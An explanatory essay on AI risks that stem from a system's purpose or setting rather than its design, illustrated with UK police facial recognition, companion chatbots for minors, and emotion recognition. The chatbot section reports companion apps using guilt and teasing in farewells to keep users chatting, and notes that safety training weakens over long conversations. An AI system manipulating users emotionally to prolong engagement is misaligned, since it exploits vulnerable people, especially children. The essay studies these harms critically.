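# Risks built into an AI system's purpose or social setting that internal redesign cannot remove

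## What it means for a risk to lie beyond redesign

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people because of faults inside them, such as unrepresentative training data, a screen that hides information the user needs, or a filter that lets abusive text through. Engineers have remedies for such faults, and much practical work on AI safety consists of finding and applying them. Other harms persist even when a system does exactly what its maker built it to do. They can come from a harmful task, from conditions where the system runs, or from the laws, markets and institutions around it.

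The idea is older than AI. Safety engineers have long accepted that some danger remains in a job however good the machine is. Researchers who study technology in use call systems "sociotechnical" when they include people and organisations as well as equipment.

### Terms

Suppose a vendor sells software that tells warehouse workers which item to fetch next. The warehouse wants each worker to fetch 400 items per shift, and the software's purpose is to get every worker to that number. The boxes are heavy, and some workers strain their backs.

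| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | Heavy boxes that workers lift at speed |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | Five back strains per 1,000 shifts, each costing a week's work |
| Intended purpose | The use for which a supplier builds and sells a system, including its users and the people to whom they apply it | Directing each worker to 400 items a shift |
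| Operating environment | The physical, organisational and human conditions in which a system runs | Deep shelves, no lifting aids, tired workers on the night shift |
| Social arrangements | The laws, institutions, inequalities, markets and rivalries that surround a system's use | Pay by the item, and a rival firm that promises next-day delivery |
| Internal redesign | Any change to data, model, training, interface or output filters that leaves purpose and setting as they are | Retraining the model to plan shorter walks |

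"Setting" is short for the operating environment and the social arrangements together.

This section uses the meanings of hazard and risk in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, in which two international standards bodies advise drafters of technical standards. The guide defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, which is too narrow for AI systems that decide on credit or benefits. This section therefore follows Schuett (2022), whose legal analysis of the European Union's draft AI law, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, takes harm to mean any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights.

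ISO/IEC also breaks the probability of harm into three parts: how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. This makes it easier to see how a social arrangement affects risk. The warehouse software affects exposure because it decides who lifts what and how often. Pay by the item affects avoidance because a worker whose back begins to hurt loses money by stopping. A vendor can greatly improve the software without changing how workers are paid.

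### The order of measures in product safety

Guide 51 sets out a procedure for dealing with risk. The people responsible for a product identify its likely users, anyone else it affects, its intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. They list the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimate the risk from each and judge whether it is tolerable. If a risk is not tolerable, they reduce it and repeat the procedure.

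Measures for reducing risk have a fixed order of priority. Designers begin with what ISO/IEC calls inherently safe design, which means changing the product to eliminate the hazard or lower the risk. If this doesn't go far enough, they add guards and protective devices. Instructions and warnings for users come last and may not substitute for design or guards. This order reflects experience of how protections fail. Protections built into the product itself are likely to keep working, but even a good guard can break or people can bypass it, and users may ignore the instructions.

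Schuett applied this order to a language model that produces toxic text. The provider first fine-tunes the model, training it further on chosen examples so that it produces less toxic text. If some still appears, the provider adds safety filters. Finally, the provider gives users adequate information and, where appropriate, training. Fine-tuning and filters are internal redesign in the table's sense, but training users is not, because it changes the human conditions in which the system runs.

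Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures taken. ISO/IEC expects that there will always be some, because all products include hazards. It discourages the label "safe" because buyers are likely to read it as a promise of no risk. The aim is tolerable risk, the level people accept in a particular context under society's current values. Schuett inferred from the logic of the draft law that development and deployment of a high-risk AI system must stop if no measure can reduce its risk to that level. However, the final text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page limits this part of a provider's duties to risks that development, design or technical information can reasonably reduce.

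We cannot tell from residual risk alone whether redesign has reached its limit, because a careless vendor leaves more of it than a careful vendor would with the same product in the same warehouse.

### The best achievable design

A stricter test holds the purpose and the setting fixed, takes the best achievable design, and asks what harm remains. Write d for a design, p for the purpose, s for the setting, and R(d, p, s) for the risk that the three produce together. Then

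R_min(p, s) = the minimum of R(d, p, s) over all achievable designs d that still serve p.

The notation is shorthand and does not come from any standard. R_min is the built-in risk, meaning the risk that remains under the best achievable internal redesign.

In the warehouse, every strain causes a week of lost work, so severity is constant and the number of strains can measure the risk. With the original software, workers suffer 12 strains per 1,000 shifts. Retraining the model to plan shorter walks makes them less tired and lowers the rate to 8. A further change that shares the heavy boxes out evenly lowers it to 5. If no achievable design does better while workers still fetch 400 items, R_min is 5. If the vendor stops after the retraining, the residual risk is 8. Of that, 5 is built in and the vendor could remove the other 3, so it would be wrong for the vendor to describe all 8 as "inherent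 in warehouse work".

Changes outside the software reduce strains further. If the owner installs lifting aids, the best design leads to 3 strains. If the owner keeps the old shelves but lowers the quota to 300 items, the best design leads to 2 strains. Lifting aids change the setting and a lower quota changes the purpose, so neither counts as internal redesign.

Without the condition that a design must still serve the purpose, R_min would be zero for almost every system, because software that never issues an instruction injures nobody. R_min is therefore only as definite as the statement of the purpose. Stating the purpose as picking "four hundred items" gives a definite minimum, whereas with "efficient picking" the minimum depends on what the speaker chooses to count as efficient.

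Most systems also cause more than one kind of harm, and ISO/IEC warns that a measure against one risk may create another that is intolerable. Suppose one design leads to 5 back strains and 4 wrist strains, while the only alternative leads to 7 and 1. Adding the lowest figure for each injury gives 6, but the lowest total either design achieves is 8. Adding separate minimums therefore understates the built-in risk whenever reducing one harm increases another.

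A system with a positive R_min may still be worth using. If human foremen with the same quota would have caused 15 strains, for example, the software is an improvement despite its built-in risk.

### How strong the claim is

The test needs both an upper and a lower bound on R_min, the lowest risk that any design can achieve, but trying out designs provides only the upper bound. The risk of any design already tried is an upper bound because the best design does at least as well as that one. Failed attempts, however many, do not establish a lower bound. Anyone who claims that redesign cannot remove a risk is claiming a lower bound above zero, and that claim is only as strong as the support for the bound.

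The strongest support for the claim that redesign cannot remove a risk is a mathematical proof. Suppose a hospital has 20 beds and uses software to rank 30 patients who each need one. Ten patients will go without a bed however the software ranks them, so no future model can change that number. But such a proof depends on its premises, and this one assumes that the number of beds is fixed. It doesn't rule out adding beds by opening a new ward.

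Far more often, people say redesign cannot remove a risk because nobody currently knows how to do it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points to chatbot users whose very long conversations weaken the effect of safety training. A conclusion that no chatbot can keep to its rules through such a conversation would be a claim about current methods, and one new training technique could refute it. Such claims need a date and an account of what people have tried, and they soon become outdated because AI changes quickly.

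In other cases a designer could easily remove the harm, but only by giving up the purpose. A kitchen knife too blunt to cut fingers is also too blunt to cut bread. Similarly, suppose a government buys software to pick out peaceful protesters for arrest. Each correct identification contributes to the harm, so a more accurate model makes matters worse, and a version that identified nobody would be harmless but useless to the buyer. This conflict follows from the purpose itself, not from a theorem or the limits of current technology. A claim of this type can still be wrong if it describes the purpose incorrectly. If the government actually needed to keep exits clear at large demonstrations, software that counted heads without identifying anyone would be enough, and the risk would come from a poor choice of design. Before accepting such a claim, one should ask whether the users need the purpose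 as stated or something broader.

### Modifiable and circumstantial risk factors

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) at the Alan Turing Institute drew a related distinction in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, an assessment procedure they proposed to the Council of Europe. They took the concept of a risk factor from medicine and public health. A risk factor is a feature of the context that precedes harm and is associated with a higher chance of it. Modifiable factors arise internally, from the practices of producing and using AI, and are more controllable. Circumstantial factors arise externally, from the technical, historical, legal, economic or political surroundings, and are less controllable. Similarly, a patient can stop smoking but can't change their age. In the warehouse, bad data on box weights would be a modifiable factor, and high local unemployment,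 which keeps injured workers from quitting, would be a circumstantial one.

Circumstantial factors correspond only loosely to built-in risk. Leslie and colleagues treat risk factors as correlates of harm and not necessarily as causes, so a factor can be present and contribute nothing. Control is also a matter of degree. In their worked example, a system is meant for a sector with vulnerable groups whom it may disproportionately affect. They class this as a "major circumstantial risk factor", but their advice includes work on bias, some of which is ordinary internal redesign. On their scale, "major" means that the team has opportunities to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. They reserve "prohibitive" for potential harms so severe, widespread and hard to remedy that these features outweigh what mitigation can achieve, and there they call for pre-emptive measures to prevent the harm.

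The proposal also counts practices of *using* a system as modifiable, even though a software vendor cannot change how a warehouse staffs its night shift. A circumstantial factor is best treated as a sign that there may be built-in risk. Whether there is depends on what the best design can do about it.

### Where the system ends

A critic can object that whether a risk lies beyond redesign depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Even an output filter is outside the system if the system is only the trained model. If the system is the whole warehouse, including its shelves, pay rules and managers, then lifting aids are a design change like any other. With a wide enough boundary, everything is part of the system and only its purpose lies beyond redesign.

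The wide view has serious support. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) draws on systems engineering to argue that safety emerges from the interactions of a system's components, which include people, processes and supporting infrastructure. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the same case with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Attention afterwards went to the broken levee, and the response was a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay attributes the harm to the combination of the storm, the levee, hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure, so work on the levee alone repairs only part of what went wrong. Standards bodies have also moved in this direction. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), a supplement to Guide 51,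 covers cases where humans, machines and the operational context reduce risk jointly.

Moving the boundary changes the label, but not which measures reduce the harm or who can take them. In the notation above, a wider boundary moves items from s into d. The minimum is then taken over more options, so it can only fall or stay the same. It is 5 strains for the software alone and 3 for the software and shelves together. The owner can remove the difference of 2, but the vendor cannot remove it by shipping a better model. People who prefer different boundaries can agree on all of these figures. The definition of internal redesign uses the narrow boundary because it is convenient for asking what a developer can achieve.

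The setting s has to be the setting as it really is. Otherwise, a vendor could define it as one in which everybody follows the manual and blame the remaining injuries on users. ISO/IEC Guide 51 largely rules this out by requiring drafters to consider misuse that is readily predictable from human behaviour, even where the supplier never intended it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that carmakers must likewise allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles. If workers paid per item skip the rest breaks that the software suggests, those breaks can't be counted as a safeguard in the design.

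Part of the objection still holds. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematical formalism cannot by itself settle what counts as safe, and that developers need channels through which the people affected can dispute the criteria. R_min has the same limit, because someone must first decide which harms to include in R and how to weight them. For example, the design that shares out the heavy boxes might track every movement each worker makes. A vendor who counts only back strains will call it the best design available, but workers who also count the strain of constant surveillance may rank it below the others, and would put the built-in risk higher than 5.

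## When a system does harm by working as intended

Greater accuracy makes most products safer, but it makes software used to arrest peaceful protesters more harmful. Simple algebra shows how the two cases differ.

Suppose a system gives n answers and a share a of them are correct. Let e be the average harm from a wrong answer and f the average harm from a correct one. The total harm is

H = n × [(1 − a) × e + a × f].

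For most products, the harm from a correct output (f) is close to zero. A spelling checker does no harm when it is right, so better accuracy can in principle remove nearly all its harm. Where f is positive, even a perfect system does harm of n × f over n uses. If f is larger than the harm from an error (e), every gain in accuracy increases the total harm.

Software that a government buys to unmask anonymous critics can do more harm as it becomes more accurate. In a hypothetical case, the software produces 1,000 names. A stranger named by mistake spends a day with the police, which we can count as 1 unit of harm, and a real critic goes to prison, which counts as 20. At 60% accuracy the total is 400 + 12,000 = 12,400 units, and at 90% it is 100 + 18,000 = 18,100. If a mistake instead counted as 20 units and a correct answer as 1, the same improvement would lower the total from 8,600 to 2,900,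 but even perfect accuracy would leave 1,000 units.

When a system performs better, buyers trust it more and use it more often and in more places, so total harm can rise even if each use does less harm. All of this assumes the system does what its maker claims, which is in doubt for software sold to read emotions from faces.

### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition in public places is a clear case, because the system has to examine everyone who passes to find the few people the police want. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a static version, in which officers mount cameras on lampposts and monitor them remotely.

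Software finds each face in the picture and converts it into a template, a list of numbers computed so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Officers have prepared a watchlist, largely from custody photographs, and the software has turned those pictures into templates too. It compares each passer-by with every entry on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold set by the police, officers nearby receive an alert, compare the two pictures themselves and decide whether to stop the person. Police say that if someone matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes their data within seconds.

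A score of 0.64 means only that two templates are that close on the software's own scale. It is not a probability, though Newsbomb's *Daily Mail* (2026), a Greek summary of a British newspaper report, gives the alert threshold as 64%, which could suggest that the software is 64% sure. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts and more missed suspects.

The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. Let q be the chance that one comparison produces a false match and W the number of entries. The chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is 1 − (1 − q)^W, which is very close to W × q when q is tiny. A list ten times as long gives roughly ten times as many false alerts.

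### What the accuracy tests found

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's measurement institute, published the best-known British test of police facial recognition. It covered software made by the Japanese company NEC and used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. Volunteers whose pictures were on a watchlist walked past the cameras among members of the public. At a threshold of 0.60, the system picked out 89% of the volunteers. It wrongly flagged 0.017% of other passers-by, or about 1 in 6,000, when the watchlist had 10,000 entries, and 0.002% when it had 1,000.

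At a threshold of 0.60, NPL also found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false alerts, but at 0.58 and 0.56, Black people set off significantly more of them than white or Asian people. The same software could therefore pass or fail a fairness test depending on the threshold the police choose.

NPL's figure for the longer list implies a q of about 1 in 60 million. Newsbomb reports a current watchlist of 18,000 people. With a list that long, the 2023 software at its 2023 threshold would have flagged about 1 in 3,300 innocent passers-by. List length matters because, as Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, pointed out, nearly every list the police use is longer than the one before (Computer Weekly, *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*, 2026).

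Police figures since then show far fewer false alerts. The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 recorded 10 among more than 3 million faces, about 1 in 300,000. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports that Greater Manchester Police claim one misidentification in more than a million scans. These are the forces' own counts, which include a false alert only if officers notice the mistake. They also don't include wanted people who walked past undetected, which NPL could measure because it knew which volunteers were on the list.

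Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned Black people, a worrying proportion, but ten cases are too few for a reliable rate. Nobody records the ethnicity of everyone who passes the cameras, so we can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from the software and how much from where the Met puts the cameras. Essex Police paused their live system in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias. They later revised their procedures and said they were confident they could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

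Retrospective facial recognition, in which police search stored pictures for an unknown suspect's face, has a worse record. In results the Home Office published in December 2025, NPL found that at a low threshold the national police database's software produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, a figure Newsbomb wrongly repeats in an account of live cameras. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office announced that independent testing had found a replacement algorithm highly accurate and unbiased, and that forces could begin using it in 2027.

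Misidentification is a serious harm. In February 2024 the Met's live facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Biometric Update reports that in January 2026 police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for nearly ten hours after a retrospective search linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Officers had compared the pictures by eye before arresting him. Better software can prevent such cases, and the figures for live cameras suggest it already prevents most of them.

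### What accuracy leaves in place

Even a facial recognition system that made no errors would have to scan everyone in the crowd. To rule out a woman on her way to work, it must measure her face and compare it with every entry on the watchlist. No change to the model removes this step, because the system finds people on the watchlist by checking everyone who passes.

Let N be the number of people who pass, c the harm to each person from the scan itself, m the share whom the system misidentifies, and e the harm of a misidentification. Then

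Risk = N × (c + m × e).

Engineers can reduce m, but they have very little influence on c, and the police choose N. Suppose a scan is only one six-thousandth as bad as a mistaken stop. At NPL's 2023 error rate of 1 in 6,000, scanning and misidentification contribute equally to the risk. At the Met's later rate of 1 in 300,000, the risk per passer-by falls by about half, and scanning accounts for 98% of what remains. If the police respond to the better software by scanning twice as many people, the total risk is slightly higher than before. The weight given to a scan here is invented, and a reader who sets c at zero will see almost pure improvement, but if c has any positive value, accuracy alone cannot bring the risk to zero.

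If police kept every template with a time and place, they could reconstruct where each person had been. Promptly deleting the data of people who match nobody prevents this, but those people still undergo an identity check without having given any reason for suspicion. Garbett objects to this check, arguing that a democracy should not monitor people it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. The check may also change behaviour. In a 2019 survey of about 1,100 Londoners for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from an event where police used the technology. These respondents were stating an intention, and it is much harder to measure whether people actually stay away.

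Officers can use the same cameras to track a wanted rapist or a campaigner. Switching from one to the other requires a new watchlist entry but no engineering. Higher accuracy means closer tracking of everyone on the list, and whether that is good depends on the list's rules, which are part of the system's social setting.

### The police case and its evidence

Police answer that the scan has almost no effect on innocent people and that the benefits are large. SC Media reports that in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. The Home Office says the suspects included people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. Across London, the Met credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested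 7 of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. Greater Manchester Police say they used their cameras to find a missing child at a carnival in August.

The yield varies a great deal by place, however. Biometric Update gives the number of faces and arrests for several forces.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
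| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments in a year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three deployments in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

Two of the four Suffolk arrests came in a deployment where the system gave no alert, so the table overstates the technology's contribution there. Arrest counts also do not show how many of those people the police would have caught by other means, or how serious the offences were.

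The Home Office also reports that overall crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% against the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. If the cameras caused these falls, that is a strong argument for them. But comparing Croydon only with its own past doesn't show whether the cause was the cameras, extra officers on the street or a wider fall in crime. Comparing it with a similar area without cameras would be a better test.

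One should also ask whether the police need the purpose as stated, as with any claim about built-in risk. Finding wanted people in a crowd requires scanning it, but the police can sometimes arrest wanted people without doing so. Mike Neville, a former Met detective who favours using officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained figures that New Statesman published in *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Of 10,431 suspect images that the Met identified in a year, software identified 2,126 and people identified the rest. These were stored images, so the figures don't show that officers could spot a fugitive in a busy street by eye. But people still make most identifications, which is relevant when a force decides where to spend its money.

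### How the law treats the scan

British law on police facial recognition dates from a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, brought against South Wales Police with the human rights group Liberty. He had passed the force's cameras while shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The High Court ruled against him in 2019, but it accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even when the police delete the data almost at once.

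In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three points. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. On a fourth point, proportionality, the judges sided with the police. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people affected.

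That refusal concerns the N × c term in the formula. Campaigners and the court treat this term differently, and neither position depends on the error rate. Campaigners multiply the interference with each person by the number of people scanned. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, called it "completely disproportionate" that Hampshire had scanned hundreds of thousands of law-abiding people. The court considered the interference with one person at a time, so a small c stays small however many people walk past.

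The judgment let police continue if they wrote better rules, and they did. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Met's revised policy. The High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026, finding that the policy placed sufficient legal constraints on the technology's use. The European Union, by contrast, prohibits most police use of live recognition in public.

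Deployment in Britain continues to grow. The Met plans to install static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and the Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans in England and Wales. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law under which police could use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and the software would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. In the formula, the bias tests act on m and the deployment rule acts on N, while ministers have accepted c in return for the benefits.

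### How companion chatbots create attachment

People who disagree about facial recognition mostly agree on what it does but dispute whether its benefits justify using it. In the debate over companion chatbots for minors, people also dispute whether the harm comes from the chatbots working as intended.

A companion chatbot talks with its user as a friend, a romantic partner or an invented character. Character.AI, the best-known such service, lets people chat with characters that other users have made. Several features together create attachment. The chatbot keeps the same personality for weeks and refers back to what the user has told it. It asks about feelings, expresses affection and seldom disagrees. When a teenager confides in it and gets a warm reply, confiding again becomes easier, which gives the chatbot more personal material to respond to. It replies at any hour, however often the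 user returns to the same subject. A human friend's own needs, including sleep, limit how much someone can lean on them.

These features attract lonely users, but they can also make those users dependent by giving them reasons to keep returning and to prefer the chatbot to people who are less patient. A company that earns money from subscriptions or time spent has little reason to reduce that dependence.

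*Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reviews several cases in which families described the result in court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide after spending his last months in a virtual romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued and agreed to settle in January 2026. In another suit, the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleges that a chatbot isolated her from them through role-play and affirmation.

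The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both figures are right, the systems often detected self-harm content, but the conversations continued. Both figures are claims made in litigation, and lawsuits don't measure how common the harm is.

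### What studies have measured

Many teenagers use AI companions. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in El Cronista, *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, 2026). In the group's 2026 report, 37% of respondents said they had discussed feelings or personal problems with a chatbot (cited in Scary Mommy, *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*, 2026). Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter rules and helped to develop New York's new law. These figures describe how teenagers use chatbots and do not measure harm.

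In the largest controlled trial, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with it each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

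The controlled evidence on adolescents comes from a study of first impressions. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two versions of a chatbot conversation. One chatbot spoke like a friend and the other made clear that it was a machine. More of the children preferred the friendly version, and those who did reported more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and peers. The children judged the two versions about equally helpful. Because they read transcripts rather than using a chatbot, the study shows which children the friendly style attracts but does not measure how months of use affect them.

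Some of the pull of companion apps comes from tactics that users did not ask for. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. In roughly four in ten, the app responded with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that it had something more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 adults, these replies led to up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics. A company can therefore remove them and still sell a companion app.

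Companion apps may also benefit some users. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The respondents were adults who had chosen to keep using the app, and the survey had no comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence of an effect. It is still a reason to be careful about assuming that removing a companion leaves a lonely person better off.

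Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than for any estimate of how large its effect is. No trial has followed minors who used a companion for months, and the policy debate needs that kind of study most.

### Character.AI's decision and the new laws

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and afterwards they could still make videos and stories with characters. The company had already tried internal redesign, including a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. Ending open-ended chat for minors changed who the product was intended to serve. But the company was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so its decision doesn't prove that a better design was impossible.

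Lawmakers started with smaller measures. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). These duties add safeguards but do not change the relationship between the user and the companion.

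New York's S 9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts the relationship a chatbot can form with a child. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, or imply a personal relationship with the child. It may not flatter, give personal opinions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or use personal information that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier. The list also covers sexual content and encouragement to self-harm or keep secrets.

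The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and then approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The original would have required age checks for every chatbot, whereas the new text requires them only for companions (both versions are in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act*, 2025).

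| | New York S 9051 | GUARD Act, as the committee reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Almost any conversational generative AI, except narrow tools such as customer service bots | Chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction |
| Effect on under-18s | They may use the chatbot without the 12 features | They may not use the companion at all |
| Age checks | A choice of methods, at least one of which works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous | Identification, or age information from a bank, operating system or app store, or another reasonable method |
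| Penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation | Fines of up to $250,000 per offence for sexual content or for inducing minors to self-harm or violence |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | On the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026; not law |

New York's law sets design rules whose effect depends on the product. A homework assistant could lose all 12 features that the law forbids and still help with homework, so its developer can comply by redesigning it. But the law effectively bans a virtual girlfriend, because it forbids what its users come for.

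### Age bans or targeted design changes

Supporters of a ban argue that companions sell simulated affection, so safeguards leave the source of the harm in place. According to the GUARD Act's findings, companions can manipulate emotions in ways that exploit minors' "developmental vulnerabilities". Safeguards can also fail when a child needs them most, because safety training tends to weaken in very long conversations, which dependent users often have. Compliance with a ban is easier to check too, since it is much easier for an inspector to find out whether a 14-year-old can open an account than whether a chatbot has been too affectionate over three months.

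Opponents reply that bans are too broad and that most of the harm comes from features a company could change. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose regards blanket bans and age verification as failed ideas from social media policy. In Congress, the CHATBOT Act from Senator Ted Cruz and others similarly relies on parental controls and consent instead of excluding children. The finding on farewells supports the opponents of bans because it identifies a harmful feature that at least one app does without.

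It is hard to say where a design rule ends and a ban begins. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsday (2025) quotes his worry that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". A rule that demands a standard no achievable design can meet keeps the product off the market, as a ban would. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes a similar criticism of New York's S 9051, claiming that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, makes the narrower point in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear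 where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a tutoring program that speaks as the pupil's teacher might count as claiming a professional relationship.

Both laws also burden adults. To keep minors away from a product or feature, an operator has to check the age of everyone who wants to use it, much as a police camera scans a whole street to find a few suspects. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act but raised concerns about the security of the data these checks would collect. New York requires operators to delete the information immediately after the check. This limits the harm, as deleting templates does, but adults must still go through the check.

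The argument depends on whether a chatbot can keep what young people value in it while losing what makes them dependent. General assistants probably can. Children in the study by Kim and colleagues found the plain version about as helpful as the friendly one, and schoolwork doesn't require a chatbot to express affection. The risk from these assistants comes mostly from design choices, and a ban would take away a useful tool for little gain. The case that the risk is built in is much stronger for products whose purpose is companionship, since a version that formed no bond would be a different product. The size of that risk for a typical teenager is unknown, so the case for banning companions for minors rests for now on precaution and a small number of terrible cases. From January 2027, researchers could compare teenagers in New York with teenagers in states that still allow the 12 features,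 which would provide the first large-scale evidence on this risk.

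## When the outcome cannot be predicted or measured well enough

Police cameras and companion chatbots mostly do what their makers claim, but many systems that judge people do not, and more engineering will not always fix them. An employer may want software that reports what a job applicant feels, but there is no agreed way to measure feelings. A school may want to predict which pupils will drop out, but the events that decide it have not happened yet. A security service may look for one attacker among a million travellers, where even a very accurate test gives mostly false alarms. The harm comes from wrong answers, so the built-in risk depends on how many the best achievable design would still give.

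### Reading emotions from faces

Emotion recognition software finds a face in a picture, measures movements such as a lowered brow, and attaches a label such as "angry". Engineers can solve the measurement problem, but inferring a feeling from the movements assumes that people have a distinct facial expression for each emotion, which they usually make when they feel that emotion and rarely make otherwise.

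Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for this claim in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, relying partly on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions. The strength of the expression and the measured emotion correlated at 0.32 on average, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Most studies did not report how often people make the same face without the emotion. In a field study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

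Suppose call-centre workers are angry in 100 out of 2,000 moments. They scowl in 20 of those 100, close to the average in the meta-analysis, and in 95 of the other 1,900 because they are concentrating or squinting at a screen. A detector that identified scowls perfectly and treated each one as anger would be wrong in 95 of 115 cases, or 83%. Better cameras and models could not lower that figure, because the detector already makes no mistakes about scowls.

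Barrett and colleagues concluded that attempts to read feelings from the face alone are at best incomplete and at worst invalid, "no matter how sophisticated the computational algorithms". But they accepted that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that detailed measurements combined with context might one day support a diagnosis. Their conclusion therefore applies to software that analyses only the face. An internal redesign that added the person's voice, words and situation might help.

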